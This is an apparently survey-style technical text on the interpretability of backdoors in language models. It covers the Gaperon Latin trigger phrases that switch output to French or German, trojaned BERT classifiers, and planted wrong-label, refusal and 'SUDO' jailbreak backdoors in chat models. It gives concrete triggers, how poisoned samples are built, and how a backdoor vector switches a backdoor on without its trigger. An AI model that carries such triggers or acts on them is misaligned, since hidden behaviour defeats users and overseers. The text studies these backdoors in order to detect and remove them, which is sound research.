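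In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the trained attention weights to a simpler model that reads each word on its own. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. On a similar task about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention gives "an explanation; not the explanation". *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments, and cites later work which found that whether attention is an explanation depends heavily on the task.

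High attention to a trigger doesn't establish that the trigger affects the output. Changing the attention pattern and seeing no effect doesn't rule out an influence either, because the model may already have copied the trigger's information to other positions.

### When one head's response is another's detection

In the induction circuit, the previous-token head's output is part of detection because the induction head reads it through its keys (K-composition). Elhage and colleagues distinguish this from V-composition, in which a later head reads an earlier head's output through its values. V-composition just moves information twice, so the two heads act like a single head with attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$, where 1 marks the earlier head and 2 the later one. Two heads can't be combined this way when the earlier one changes the later one's queries or keys, because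 that changes the later head's attention pattern.

Freezing the patterns therefore keeps V-composition and removes Q- and K-composition. If a researcher freezes the induction head's pattern on a repeated sequence and then removes the previous-token head, copying should barely change, because the induction head still attends to the right token. If the pattern is free to change, the same removal breaks copying. This difference helps locate detection, but an analysis with frozen patterns can miss the detector completely. The earlier analysis of the "Aunt Sally" prompt had this problem, and Kamath and colleagues say that it made their group's previous method useless for many prompts.

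MLP layers make detection even harder to separate from its effect. Their neurons are nonlinear, so freezing the attention patterns no longer makes the model linear. MLP layers can also recognise combinations, as in the "keep … in" example, so a trigger may pass through several rounds of matching and writing before it affects the output.

### Patching the pattern and the values

Researchers usually test a head by patching its whole output. This can show that the head matters, but not why, because the output is a product of the pattern and the values. Let $A_1$ and $V_1$ be the pattern and values with a trigger, and $A_0$ and $V_0$ those with a harmless replacement. A whole-output patch changes $A_0V_0$ to $A_1V_1$, which changes the pattern and the values together. The mixed products $A_1V_0$ and $A_0V_1$ isolate the effects of the pattern and the values, respectively.

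For example, suppose the trigger gets 80% of the attention and has a value of 10, its replacement gets 10% and has a value of 2, and all other values are zero. The head's output in each of the four combinations is:

| | Value without trigger (2) | Value with trigger (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern without trigger (0.1)** | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Pattern with trigger (0.8)** | 1.6 | 8.0 |

The whole-output patch raises the output by 7.8. Patching only the pattern raises it by 1.4, or 18% of the total, and patching only the values raises it by 0.8. The remaining 5.6 appears only when both change. Restoring only the old pattern in the triggered run lowers the output from 8.0 to 1.0, a drop equal to 90% of the total effect. The pattern's apparent importance therefore depends on the starting run, so a careful study has to report both directions.

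*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) separates detection from effect for function vectors, which are combined head outputs that represent the task shown by the examples in a prompt. It measures how much context improves these vectors through the attention pattern and, separately, through the values. Across 180 combinations of model, dataset and prompt format with ambiguous examples, the pattern contributed noticeably in 146, the values alone did in 3, and neither did in the remaining 31.

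In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts with either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and measured how the counts changed its preference between two unrelated answer words. With the Bs first, setting one head's output to zero at the last position removed 91% of the effect. Exchanging the head's average outputs between the two conditions reproduced about 97% of it. The head clearly matters, but because both interventions change its whole output, they don't show how it contributes. It might compare the symbols through its attention pattern or just copy a comparison made by earlier layers.

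Li and colleagues also used symbol prompts that required a yes or no answer to find eight heads. They then removed these heads while the model judged which of two claims had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. They caution that the two tasks may share a way of weighing evidence, or only a way of producing "yes" and "no".

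#### Making the two patches give different answers

The clearest experiments choose prompts so that each patch should produce a different answer. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) does this in looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. In the first run, the model has to follow the link C → D. In the second, it has to follow A → B, but the prompt also contains C → E. Copying the first run's attention pattern into the second should make the heads read the second prompt's entry for C, changing the answer from B to E. Copying the heads' whole output from the first run should change the answer to D.

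In the two models tested, pattern patches produced E in 77.8% and 71.1% of cases, and output patches produced D in 80.9% and 93.8%. If C had led to D in both prompts, both kinds of patch would have given the same answer, and the test could not have distinguished their effects.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, go a step further and separate the queries from the keys. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that takes images as well as text. Each image was a row of panels with a shape and a letter in each, and the model had to name the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. A few "binding heads" select the right panel at the word "star", well before the model answers. The researchers patched these and similar heads from a run with a different image and question:

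| Patched at the word for the shape | What should move | Cases with the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | which shape to find | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | where each shape is | 83.1% |
| Those queries and keys together | the selected panel | 95.0% |
| Whole outputs of the 16 binding heads | the selected panel | 85.9% |
| Image values read by the binding heads | nothing | 95.4% |

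The whole-output patch moved the selected panel, but it couldn't have shown that the queries carry the request and the keys carry the layout.

In the last row, changing the values had almost no effect. Gandikota and colleagues think the values still contain each panel's location, which this patch can't reveal because each panel is in the same place in both images.

Another set of 16 "relay heads" then moves the selected panel's location to the colon where the answer begins. Patching only the values of these heads changed the answer in 87.5% of cases. Changing these values alters where later heads read from, so a value patch doesn't always test the response.

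Researchers can run such tests with standard tools such as the open-source library TransformerLens. A function in its *transformer_lens.patching* module patches every head's output, query, key, value and pattern separately. Researchers can also scale a pattern instead of replacing it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) adds $\log\lambda$ to the scores of chosen tokens, which multiplies their weight relative to all other tokens by $\lambda$ and leaves the head's values unchanged. With $\lambda = 3$, a weight of 50% becomes 75%.

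#### Steering only the keys

A pattern patch tests whether it matters where a head attends, but not which property of the trigger caused the head to attend there. To test that, a researcher can change one feature in the key and leave the values unchanged, as Kamath and colleagues did with "Aunt Sally". Changing the feature in the residual stream would also change the values and the input to later layers at that position.

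Other heads may compensate for such an edit. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. A weak effect from editing one head therefore doesn't rule it out as a detector.

A strong effect can also be misleading. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* describes a single direction in an MLP layer that had a large effect when patched, although patching the entire layer did not. Patching only that direction had activated a normally dormant pathway. Steering a key feature could in principle do the same, so it helps to check that the feature also varies naturally between prompts with and without the trigger.

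### A working criterion

The simplest way to label heads is by where they attend. *Many Biases, One Circuit* studies prompts with a cue that favours one answer letter. It calls heads that attend mostly to this letter "readers", and heads that have a large patching effect but attend mostly elsewhere "writers". In Gemma-2-2b, replacing the outputs of three early readers with those from a prompt without the cue reversed 17 of the 76 answers that the cue had changed. Doing the same to three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10. The writers evidently respond to more than the readers' outputs, and attention to a trigger is only weak evidence that a head detects it for the rest of the model.

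A criterion based on effects works better. It needs a prompt with the trigger and a close match without it, plus two tests:

1. **Pattern test.** Exchange only the component's attention pattern between the two runs. Does the response start or stop?
2. **Direct test.** Copy the component's whole output from the triggered run into the other, but freeze all later attention patterns and MLP activations. Does the response still appear?

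A component is a responder if it passes the direct test. It is a detector if it passes the pattern test, or if its output affects the response only when later components are free to react. It can be both. Applied to the circuits above, the criterion should give these results, although only the pattern result for the binding heads comes from an experiment of this kind:

| Component | Pattern test | Direct test | Label |
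|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads in Qwen3-VL | pass | fail | detector |
| Previous-token head | fail | fail | detector |
| Induction head | pass | pass | both |
| Head that turns a finished signal at a fixed position into logits | fail | pass | responder |

The previous-token head fails the pattern test because it attends to the preceding position whatever token is there. Only the information it copies depends on the token, and this matters because the induction head later matches against it. Relay heads get the same label as the previous-token head, although one could also call them carriers. An MLP neuron has no attention pattern, so the pattern test has to use its activation, a single number that also sets its output. The "Nobel Peace" neuron would therefore count as both detecting the trigger and producing its effect.

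The direct test is strict because it excludes any head whose output later layers still have to turn into logits, such as the translation head in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. Freezing only the attention patterns gives a looser test, and the difference between the two results indicates how much the MLP layers contribute. Most components will pass each test to some degree, so the size of the effect is more informative than a pass-or-fail label.

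The same approach can locate the boundary between the stages in the residual stream. Gandikota and colleagues copied the whole residual stream vector at the colon from one run to another. Copying it at any layer up to 20 almost never changed the answer. At layers 23 to 29, the model answered with the letter in the second image's panel at the location selected in the first run, so the vector still contained a location. From layer 30 onwards, at least 95% of answers were the first run's letter.

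A Latin phrase that switches the model to French allows a similar test. A researcher could copy the stream vector from a document containing the phrase into an unrelated English document. If the model then writes the French word that fits the second document, the vector contains a general signal, and if it writes the first document's next word, the vector already contains that specific response. The first result wouldn't show whether the signal records that the Latin phrase has occurred or instructs the model to write French, because both would produce the same word.

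## How does a trigger planted in pretraining reach the output?

The Gaperon models learned a Latin trigger phrase and the response to it from pretraining data. Because the phrase is known and the response is easy to measure, researchers can follow the trigger from its tokens to the output. Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, and Lasnier and colleagues compared models of three sizes. Their results suggest that heads in early layers gather information about the phrase at one position, and that later components, some of which also handle ordinary French, produce the response.

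### The planted phrases

Each Gaperon model contains two triggers. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the model to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Forensics*). In the training samples, the trigger often interrupts a sentence, and the text continues in translation. One sample begins "Some automatic brewers which brew", followed by the German trigger and then the German for "hot drinks such as coffee or tea". The model therefore has to change the language while keeping the meaning.

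The triggers are also very rare. The 8-billion-parameter model saw each French sample once in four trillion tokens of training, or about one sample per 156 million tokens. The *Gaperon* tests show that this was enough at every size:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (later studies call it 1B) | 16 | 512 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
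| 24B | 40 | 1,280 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The German trigger works almost as well as the French one, although German makes up less than 1% of the training text.

### Gathering nine tokens into one position

The French phrase has three words of three tokens each. Kulumba and colleagues put it at the end of an English prompt, so its last token is also the last position in the text. They measured the response as $D$, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens. For comparison, they ran the same prompt with random noise in place of the embeddings of the trigger tokens. They then restored one activation at a time and calculated the recovery:

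$$R = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Restoring the residual stream at only the last position had little effect in the first layers. Recovery then rose through layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0), most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Restoring the stream at all nine trigger positions gave about 100% recovery from layer 0 onwards. The information therefore starts out spread over the nine positions, and attention heads have to move it to the last one.

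No single head accounts for most of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues patched the output of each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the strongest recovered only about 3% of the effect. The top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, every head's effect was close to zero.

Patching one head may recover almost nothing if a later component also needs other information, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. These small effects therefore don't show that many heads each contribute a little independently. The single-head results leave most of the effect unaccounted for, and some of that missing part probably depends on combinations of heads.

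The noise is a bigger problem because, in 6 of 10 outputs that the researchers checked, it made the model produce broken text, such as repeated characters or HTML tags, instead of normal English. They therefore repeated some measurements, replacing the trigger tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of". The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. But at layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with English words.

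A difference in baselines can't explain this gap. The median of $D$ was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with English words, so the denominator was about 6.4 with noise and 7.9 with words. The larger denominator should have made the recovery with words slightly smaller. Kulumba and colleagues think that noise damages the trigger positions so badly that heads in layers 4 to 7 can't finish gathering the phrase, even after the last position is restored.

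The last position may therefore contain much of the signal by layer 3, earlier than the noise results suggest. Kulumba and colleagues did not repeat the single-head measurements with English words, so the figure of 3% per head comes from the less reliable method, in the layers where the choice of method seems to matter most.

### Order within words and between words

To find out what the model recognises, Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the phrase. Call its words A, B and C. They first changed the order of the words but kept each word's three tokens together:

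| Word order | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A (full reversal) | 69.8% |

They then shuffled all nine trigger tokens and used a slightly different measure, whether French tokens had more logit mass than English ones. This was true for 98% of prompts with the original phrase and 12% with the shuffled tokens. The median of $D$ fell from +5.5 to −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts without any trigger tokens.

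The researchers conclude that the model first recognises each word, which requires its tokens to be in the right order, and then adds up the results at the last position. If $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$ are what the heads write there for each word, the total contribution is

$$u_A + u_B + u_C$$

which is the same in any order. Early heads and MLP layers could recognise each word at its last token, as they can with any adjacent tokens, and other heads could then copy the three results to the last position.

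The attention patterns are compatible with this. In layers 3 to 6, attention from the last position was concentrated on the last four trigger tokens, peaking at about 10 to 12%. These tokens are the last token of the second word, where a summary of that word would be, and the whole third word. With shuffled tokens, the attention was spread out.

Rearranging the words also changes the final token, where the query is formed. The original phrase ends with the last token of C, B C A with the last token of A, and A C B with the last token of B. All three orders work, so the heads can't depend on a query from one particular final token.

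A simple sum doesn't explain why the full reversal, C B A, works less well. C A B also starts with C and B C A also ends with A, so neither feature alone can be the reason. C B A is the only order in which no two words keep their original relative order, so the heads may respond somewhat more strongly when earlier words come first. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the reversed words end up in positions that conflict with those later heads are tuned to. A single exception isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

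The signal can also weaken with little change in the success rate. A reordered phrase might lower $D$ considerably and still produce French almost every time, because the output switches as long as French scores highest.

The sum predicts that two of the three words would give a partial signal, but Kulumba and colleagues did not test the phrase with a word missing. The shuffled prompts are no substitute, because a random order of nine tokens leaves at least one of the three words intact only about 4% of the time.

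In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-6.9B to switch from English to German after a different three-word Latin phrase. Some of their models at first also switched after a similar-looking phrase, but further training on clean text mostly stopped this. The learned match can therefore depend fairly precisely on the words, although the Gaperon results show that it depends less on their order.

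### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, at each layer to distinguish French from English text. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. With the trigger, however, they classified the stream at the last position as English through most of the middle and late layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, even after the phrase had reached that position. They classified it as French only at the very end.

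The signal was still present in the stream at the last position. When the researchers replaced that stream with its corrupted version, the French response disappeared, whichever layer they chose. When the corruption used English words, the replacement removed around 95% of the effect. They describe the signal as taking a "latent detour" in directions orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French. If so, a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

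The claim about orthogonality is weaker than the claim about the probes. The French direction at each layer is an average over 30 pairs of sentences, and the directions from those pairs were consistent only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is best hidden, they varied so much that the average means little. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that these layers have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

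Near-orthogonality would also be unremarkable, because two random directions in the stream's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. Each probe has 4,096 weights but was trained on only 60 vectors, so many different probes could separate the training sentences perfectly and still disagree about triggered text. The experiment shows that ordinary language probes can miss a signal that affects the output, but not that the signal has its own subspace.

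The researchers also call the last position a serial bottleneck, with no parallel route through other positions. This must be partly true, because the model predicts the next token from that position alone. Corrupting it in an early layer tests the claim better, because later heads could read the phrase again. But the last position also contains the final trigger token, so this corruption damages the phrase too.

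Another of their experiments suggests that some later heads read the phrase again. The researchers set the keys and values at the trigger positions to zero. Doing this only in the last few layers had no effect, but extending it back to layer 17 gradually weakened the French response. If the last position had contained everything the model needed by layer 7, zeroing the trigger positions from layer 17 onward should not have weakened the response.

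### How the last MLP layer writes French

Restoring only the output of the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, recovered 62% of the French preference, by far the most of any single component, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. The attention output of layer 17 was second at 22%, but its standard deviation was 15 points, and removing or patching it in further tests had no reliable effect on the trigger.

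Kulumba and colleagues add these two figures and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But the figures are not shares of a total, because the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 each had an effect between −5 and −20%, which adds up to between −130 and −520%. The researchers regard these negative values as a side effect of putting one triggered activation into an otherwise corrupted run. The 62% therefore shows only that this MLP's output can restore most of the French preference by itself.

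This is good evidence that the last MLP belongs to the response stage, because only a final normalization and the unembedding come between it and the logits. It doesn't show where the response stage begins, since an earlier component may already have converted the signal that the phrase is present into a signal to write French.

### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier and colleagues looked for such components among the attention heads. They asked whether the heads that matter for the trigger also matter when a model continues ordinary French or German text. To find each group, they averaged a head's output over many prompts and patched that average into a different kind of prompt:

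| Group | Average output comes from | Patched into |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger heads | English text followed by the real phrase | English text followed by a fake Latin phrase |
| Language heads | text in the target language, without a trigger | English text, without a trigger |

In both cases, the effect of a patch was how much it raised the log probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. Each group consisted of the ten heads with the largest effects.

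The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap. It is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have in total:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two groups of ten heads have $x$ heads in common, their Jaccard index is $x/(20-x)$. Across the three model sizes and two languages, the index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two groups shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German.

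Two groups of ten heads picked at random from the model's 1,024 would share only about 0.1 heads on average. That baseline is a little too low, because the two groups being compared come mostly from the later layers. But even if all the heads were picked from the last 11 layers, the groups would share only about 0.3 heads by chance.

Lasnier and colleagues also found language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models. Many were the same heads as for French and German, so the overlap isn't just a result of planting the triggers. The model seems to have a common set of heads for the output language, and the triggers work through these heads.

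The shared heads also produce similar output after a trigger and in ordinary text of the same language. For the most strongly shared head in each model, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases. It was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero. The head's output is therefore specific to the language, although a cosine of 0.37, the figure for French in the 8B model, allows for a large difference between triggered and ordinary output.

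Removing the shared heads gave a less consistent result. It made German continuations harder for all three models to predict, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. By contrast, *Translation Heads* (2026), a study of machine translation with language models, found that removing just 1% of the language heads left a model unable to keep to the target language.

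The measure may also have hidden an effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues calculated perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, over the whole continuation. After the first few French words, the model can use those words to continue in French, and the trigger hardly matters. A head could therefore be important for the switch to French and still have little effect on the average over the continuation.

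### Early heads gather, late heads choose the language

Kulumba and colleagues describe heads in layers 3 to 7, while the strongest trigger heads in Lasnier and colleagues' 8B model include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. The simplest explanation for this apparent disagreement is that the two studies found different stages, with the early heads gathering the phrase and the late heads helping to select the output language.

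Lasnier and colleagues also found evidence for the early stage when they patched the whole stream at each trigger position and layer. The trigger's effect became concentrated at the last trigger token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models. In the 8B model, this happened by about layer 4. That fits the 47% recovery at layer 3 better than the 1% that Kulumba and colleagues measured with noise. In the 24B model, it happened in the first 4 to 7 of 40 layers.

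The German trigger in the smallest model was the one exception. It first formed at an intermediate token and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16. Lasnier and colleagues think an induction head might have copied it there. The range of 7.5 to 25% therefore doesn't describe the whole process in every model.

The methods also explain why each study missed the other's heads. A search for the ten strongest heads will miss early heads that each carry only a few percent of the effect, and Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6. The two studies agree on layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues found a head that ranked highly for both triggers and Kulumba and colleagues found their largest attention effect.

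Neither study traces a complete path from the early heads through the late heads to the last MLP. The late heads might supply the signal that the MLP reads, or they might add to the French logits separately. The patching experiments in both studies measured only the first token after the trigger, so they give little evidence about how the model keeps producing French.

### Features that detect and features that control

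Antoun and colleagues measured longer outputs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 8B model and looked for features that were active on the last trigger token but not in ordinary text or translation requests. They then removed up to ten of these features at a time and classified the language of the next 64 tokens.

In layer 15, they found nearly perfect detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Only the features in the residual stream had much control over the response:

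| Features removed in layer 15 | Largest fall in French responses | Largest fall in German responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP output | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 79 points (82% to 3%) | 92 points (92% to 0%) |

One set of autoencoders was trained on text with extra examples of the triggers. Adding a single residual stream feature from this set to English prompts without a trigger made the model write French in 89% of cases, but no feature from the set did the same for German. A layer-15 feature from another autoencoder, trained without any trigger examples, made the model write German in 93% of cases, so adding a single direction can be enough to produce German.

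Attention may still affect the response as well as detect the trigger. The early heads have already written the signal into the residual stream by layer 15, so removing what layer 15 adds leaves most of it in place. Removing a feature from the attention outputs of layers 3 to 7 might have had a much larger effect, but Antoun and colleagues didn't train autoencoders on those outputs in this model. The detectors may also be less specific than they look, because the comparison texts didn't include fake or shuffled Latin phrases.

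In the autoencoder with the strongest French results, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. The two phrases share no words, so this feature can't represent a particular word. It might represent "a trigger has occurred", or just an unusual Latin phrase. Something else has to determine whether the model writes French or German. The two triggers shared strong detector features in 13 of 27 layers of the 8B model and in none of the 10 comparable layers of the 1B model. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend in attention heads, with the Jaccard index between French and German trigger heads rising from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the 24B model.

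In layer 31, after the last MLP, features associated with the trigger no longer controlled the response. Removing them changed the share of French responses from 71% to 77%, and adding them to ordinary prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language choice the model has already made.

### Does the QK circuit recognise the phrase?

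The head experiments by Kulumba et al. and Lasnier et al. both patched whole head outputs, so they didn't isolate the QK circuit. Zeroing the keys and values at the trigger positions doesn't separate the attention pattern from the values either.

The early heads could therefore work in two ways. Their queries might match keys that identify parts of the phrase, so that they attend to these tokens only when the phrase is present. Or the heads might attend to the last few tokens whatever those are, and the values and the MLP layers would then recognise the phrase. Attention changed when the tokens were shuffled, which favours the first possibility, but this change could be a side effect with no influence on the output.

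Pattern-only patching could test whether the heads in layers 3 to 7 attend by position or match the content of the phrase. A researcher could take their attention patterns from a prompt with the real phrase and put them into a prompt with a fake phrase of the same length, then do the reverse. If the heads attend by position, neither swap should change the output much. If they match content, the patterns from the fake phrase should weaken the French response to the real one.

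Testing the keys of one head would be harder in these models. The 8B model has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Editing one set of keys changes what all four heads can match, while editing a query can affect just one head.

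## What do attention heads do in backdoors added by fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. If some of that data contains a trigger, the model can learn a backdoor either by changing its existing heads or by using them as they are. In small classifiers, a few heads clearly learn to attend to the trigger. In newer chat models, researchers have found heads that help produce the planted response, but they know much less about which heads match the trigger.

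### Attention to the trigger in BERT

Early studies used BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. In a backdoored model, adding a neutral word such as "entirely" flips the label. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found that some heads also shift their attention to the trigger. For example, a head that normally attends to "brilliant" attends to "entirely" when the review contains it. Wang (2024), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models*, looked for "trigger heads", in which most tokens give their highest attention weight to the trigger. Wang found at least one such head in 90 of 95 backdoored models and none in 94 clean ones.

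Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, measured the average weight that the trigger gets from all positions in the text:

| Average attention to | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, all heads | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Trigger, top 1% of heads | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens, all heads | 0.040 | 0.037 |

In a BERT model of this size, the top 1% of heads is only one or two heads. Because attention to the trigger averages 0.89 in those heads, at least 78% of positions must give the trigger more than half of their attention. If a share $p$ of positions gave it half or less, the average could be at most $1 - p/2$, so $p$ can't exceed 22%.

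The simplest explanation is that detection in these heads is key-driven, meaning that it depends on the unary term of the score (mean query with specific key) and not on the token at the query position. The average weight of a token in clean text was 0.039, which implies texts of about 25 tokens. If the other 24 tokens all score 0, a weight of 0.89 requires a score of

$$s = \ln\frac{24 \times 0.89}{0.11} \approx 5.3$$

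compared with about 1.9 for the weight of 0.21 in clean models.

Induction heads depend mostly on the pairwise term, so they can respond to any repeated token, whereas a key-driven head responds only to tokens whose keys match its average query.

The attention patterns don't quite prove that the query is irrelevant. The heads that switch to the trigger are mostly in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, and earlier layers could already have spread information about the trigger to every position, so the queries might also depend on whether the trigger is present. A researcher could check this by computing attention with queries from a clean review and keys from the same review with the trigger added. If detection depends only on the key, the trigger should still get most of the attention.

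#### Removing the heads that switch

Lyu also tested whether these heads cause the wrong label. In models trained on IMDB film reviews, an average of about 5 heads shifted their attention to the trigger from sentiment words, 14 from separators such as full stops, and 7 from other words. Removing all of them raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 31 percentage points. Before this removal, the models mislabeled about 97% of triggered reviews, so roughly two thirds still got the wrong label afterward. On three other datasets, the gain was 22 to 32 points.

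Even these gains may overstate the heads' role, because the removal also deleted the part of the residual stream that lines up with each head. The heads contribute to the backdoor, but the models must have other ways to turn the trigger into the wrong label.

### Three backdoors in two chat models

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied larger models that generate text, Llama-2-7B-chat from Meta and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba. They gave each model three backdoors, in separate copies:

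- **Wrong label.** Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article make the model confuse the categories "World" and "Sports".
- **Refusal.** "Current year: 2024" at the start of an ordinary request makes the model refuse it.
- **Jailbreak.** The word "SUDO" in a harmful request makes the model comply.

The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each chosen matrix. They applied it to all the attention and MLP matrices, so the backdoors could form in either kind of component.

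From layer 1 onwards, probes trained on the model's state at the last token of the prompt distinguished triggered from clean prompts with 90 to 100% accuracy. A probe trained on one layer also worked almost perfectly on neighbouring layers, and after layer 17 the probes became largely interchangeable.

High accuracy is weak evidence about the backdoor because the triggered prompts contain extra words, and a clean model's heads would probably also carry some information about those words to the last position. In the Gaperon models, Antoun and colleagues found many features that detect a trigger almost perfectly but have little effect on the response.

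#### How the ranking works

To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts. They then put this average into the model's run on a clean prompt, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the planted response became. For head $h$, clean prompt $x$ and planted response $y'$ with $|y'|$ tokens, the effect is

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y' \mid x,\; a_h = \bar a_h)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

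where $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar a_h$ is its average with the trigger. The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into a typical probability per token.

Most heads had almost no effect. The strongest reported head, in layer 30 of Llama-2 with the refusal backdoor, raised the per-token probability by about 20 percentage points. An increase of this size doesn't mean the model starts to refuse. For example, if the first token of a ten-token refusal has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and each later token is nearly certain once the refusal has begun, the per-token probability is 0.32. Raising the first token's probability to 1 in 1,000 increases the per-token probability to 0.50, but the model would still refuse only about once in 1,000 responses.

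### Removing the top-ranked heads

Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. The attack success rate (%) fell by very different amounts:

| Model | Backdoor | 0 heads removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
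| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8 | 60.9 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.9 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

The abstract's claim that removing about 3% of the heads reduces the success rate by over 90% holds for only two of the six backdoors, the wrong label and the jailbreak in Llama-2. For the other four, removing 32 heads cut the success rate by 67%, 31%, 30% and 9% of its original value. The refusal backdoor in Qwen still worked 90.6% of the time. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the abstract's claim in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version of the paper.

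The success rate can also hide gradual changes. Suppose the trigger gives the planted answer a lead of 10 logits, and removing each head cuts that lead by one. The planted answer would still win after eight heads are removed, but lose after eleven. The wrong-label backdoor in Llama-2 fits this pattern, since its success rate barely changes with up to 8 heads removed and collapses at 16. The heads removed early may therefore matter as much as the later ones.

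Redundancy can't explain why the refusal backdoor in Qwen worked more often with 32 heads removed than with 16. Some of the extra 16 heads were probably suppressing the refusal. They ranked high when patched one at a time into clean prompts, but that doesn't show what they do when the trigger and all the other heads are present.

The wrong-label rates are all multiples of 1/62, so that test probably used only 62 prompts, and each one changes the rate by 1.6 points. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. Broken text would count as a success for the jailbreak backdoor but as a failure for the refusal backdoor, which required an exact sentence. The table doesn't include results for removing 32 random heads, so general damage to the model could explain some of the drops.

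### Producing the response without the trigger

The same heads can switch the backdoor on. Yu and colleagues added up the average triggered outputs of the 32 top-ranked heads to get a "backdoor vector":

$$V = \sum_{h \in \text{top } 32} \bar a_h$$

At a single layer, they added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of clean prompts, or subtracted it from the stream on triggered prompts. The table shows the success rate (%) at the layer where each change worked best, with vectors made from 32 random heads for comparison. Without the trigger or the vector, every backdoor had a success rate of zero.

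| Model | Backdoor | Clean prompt, vector added | Clean prompt, random vector added | Triggered prompt, vector subtracted | Triggered prompt, random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 48.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 92.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 66.0 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 85.2 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
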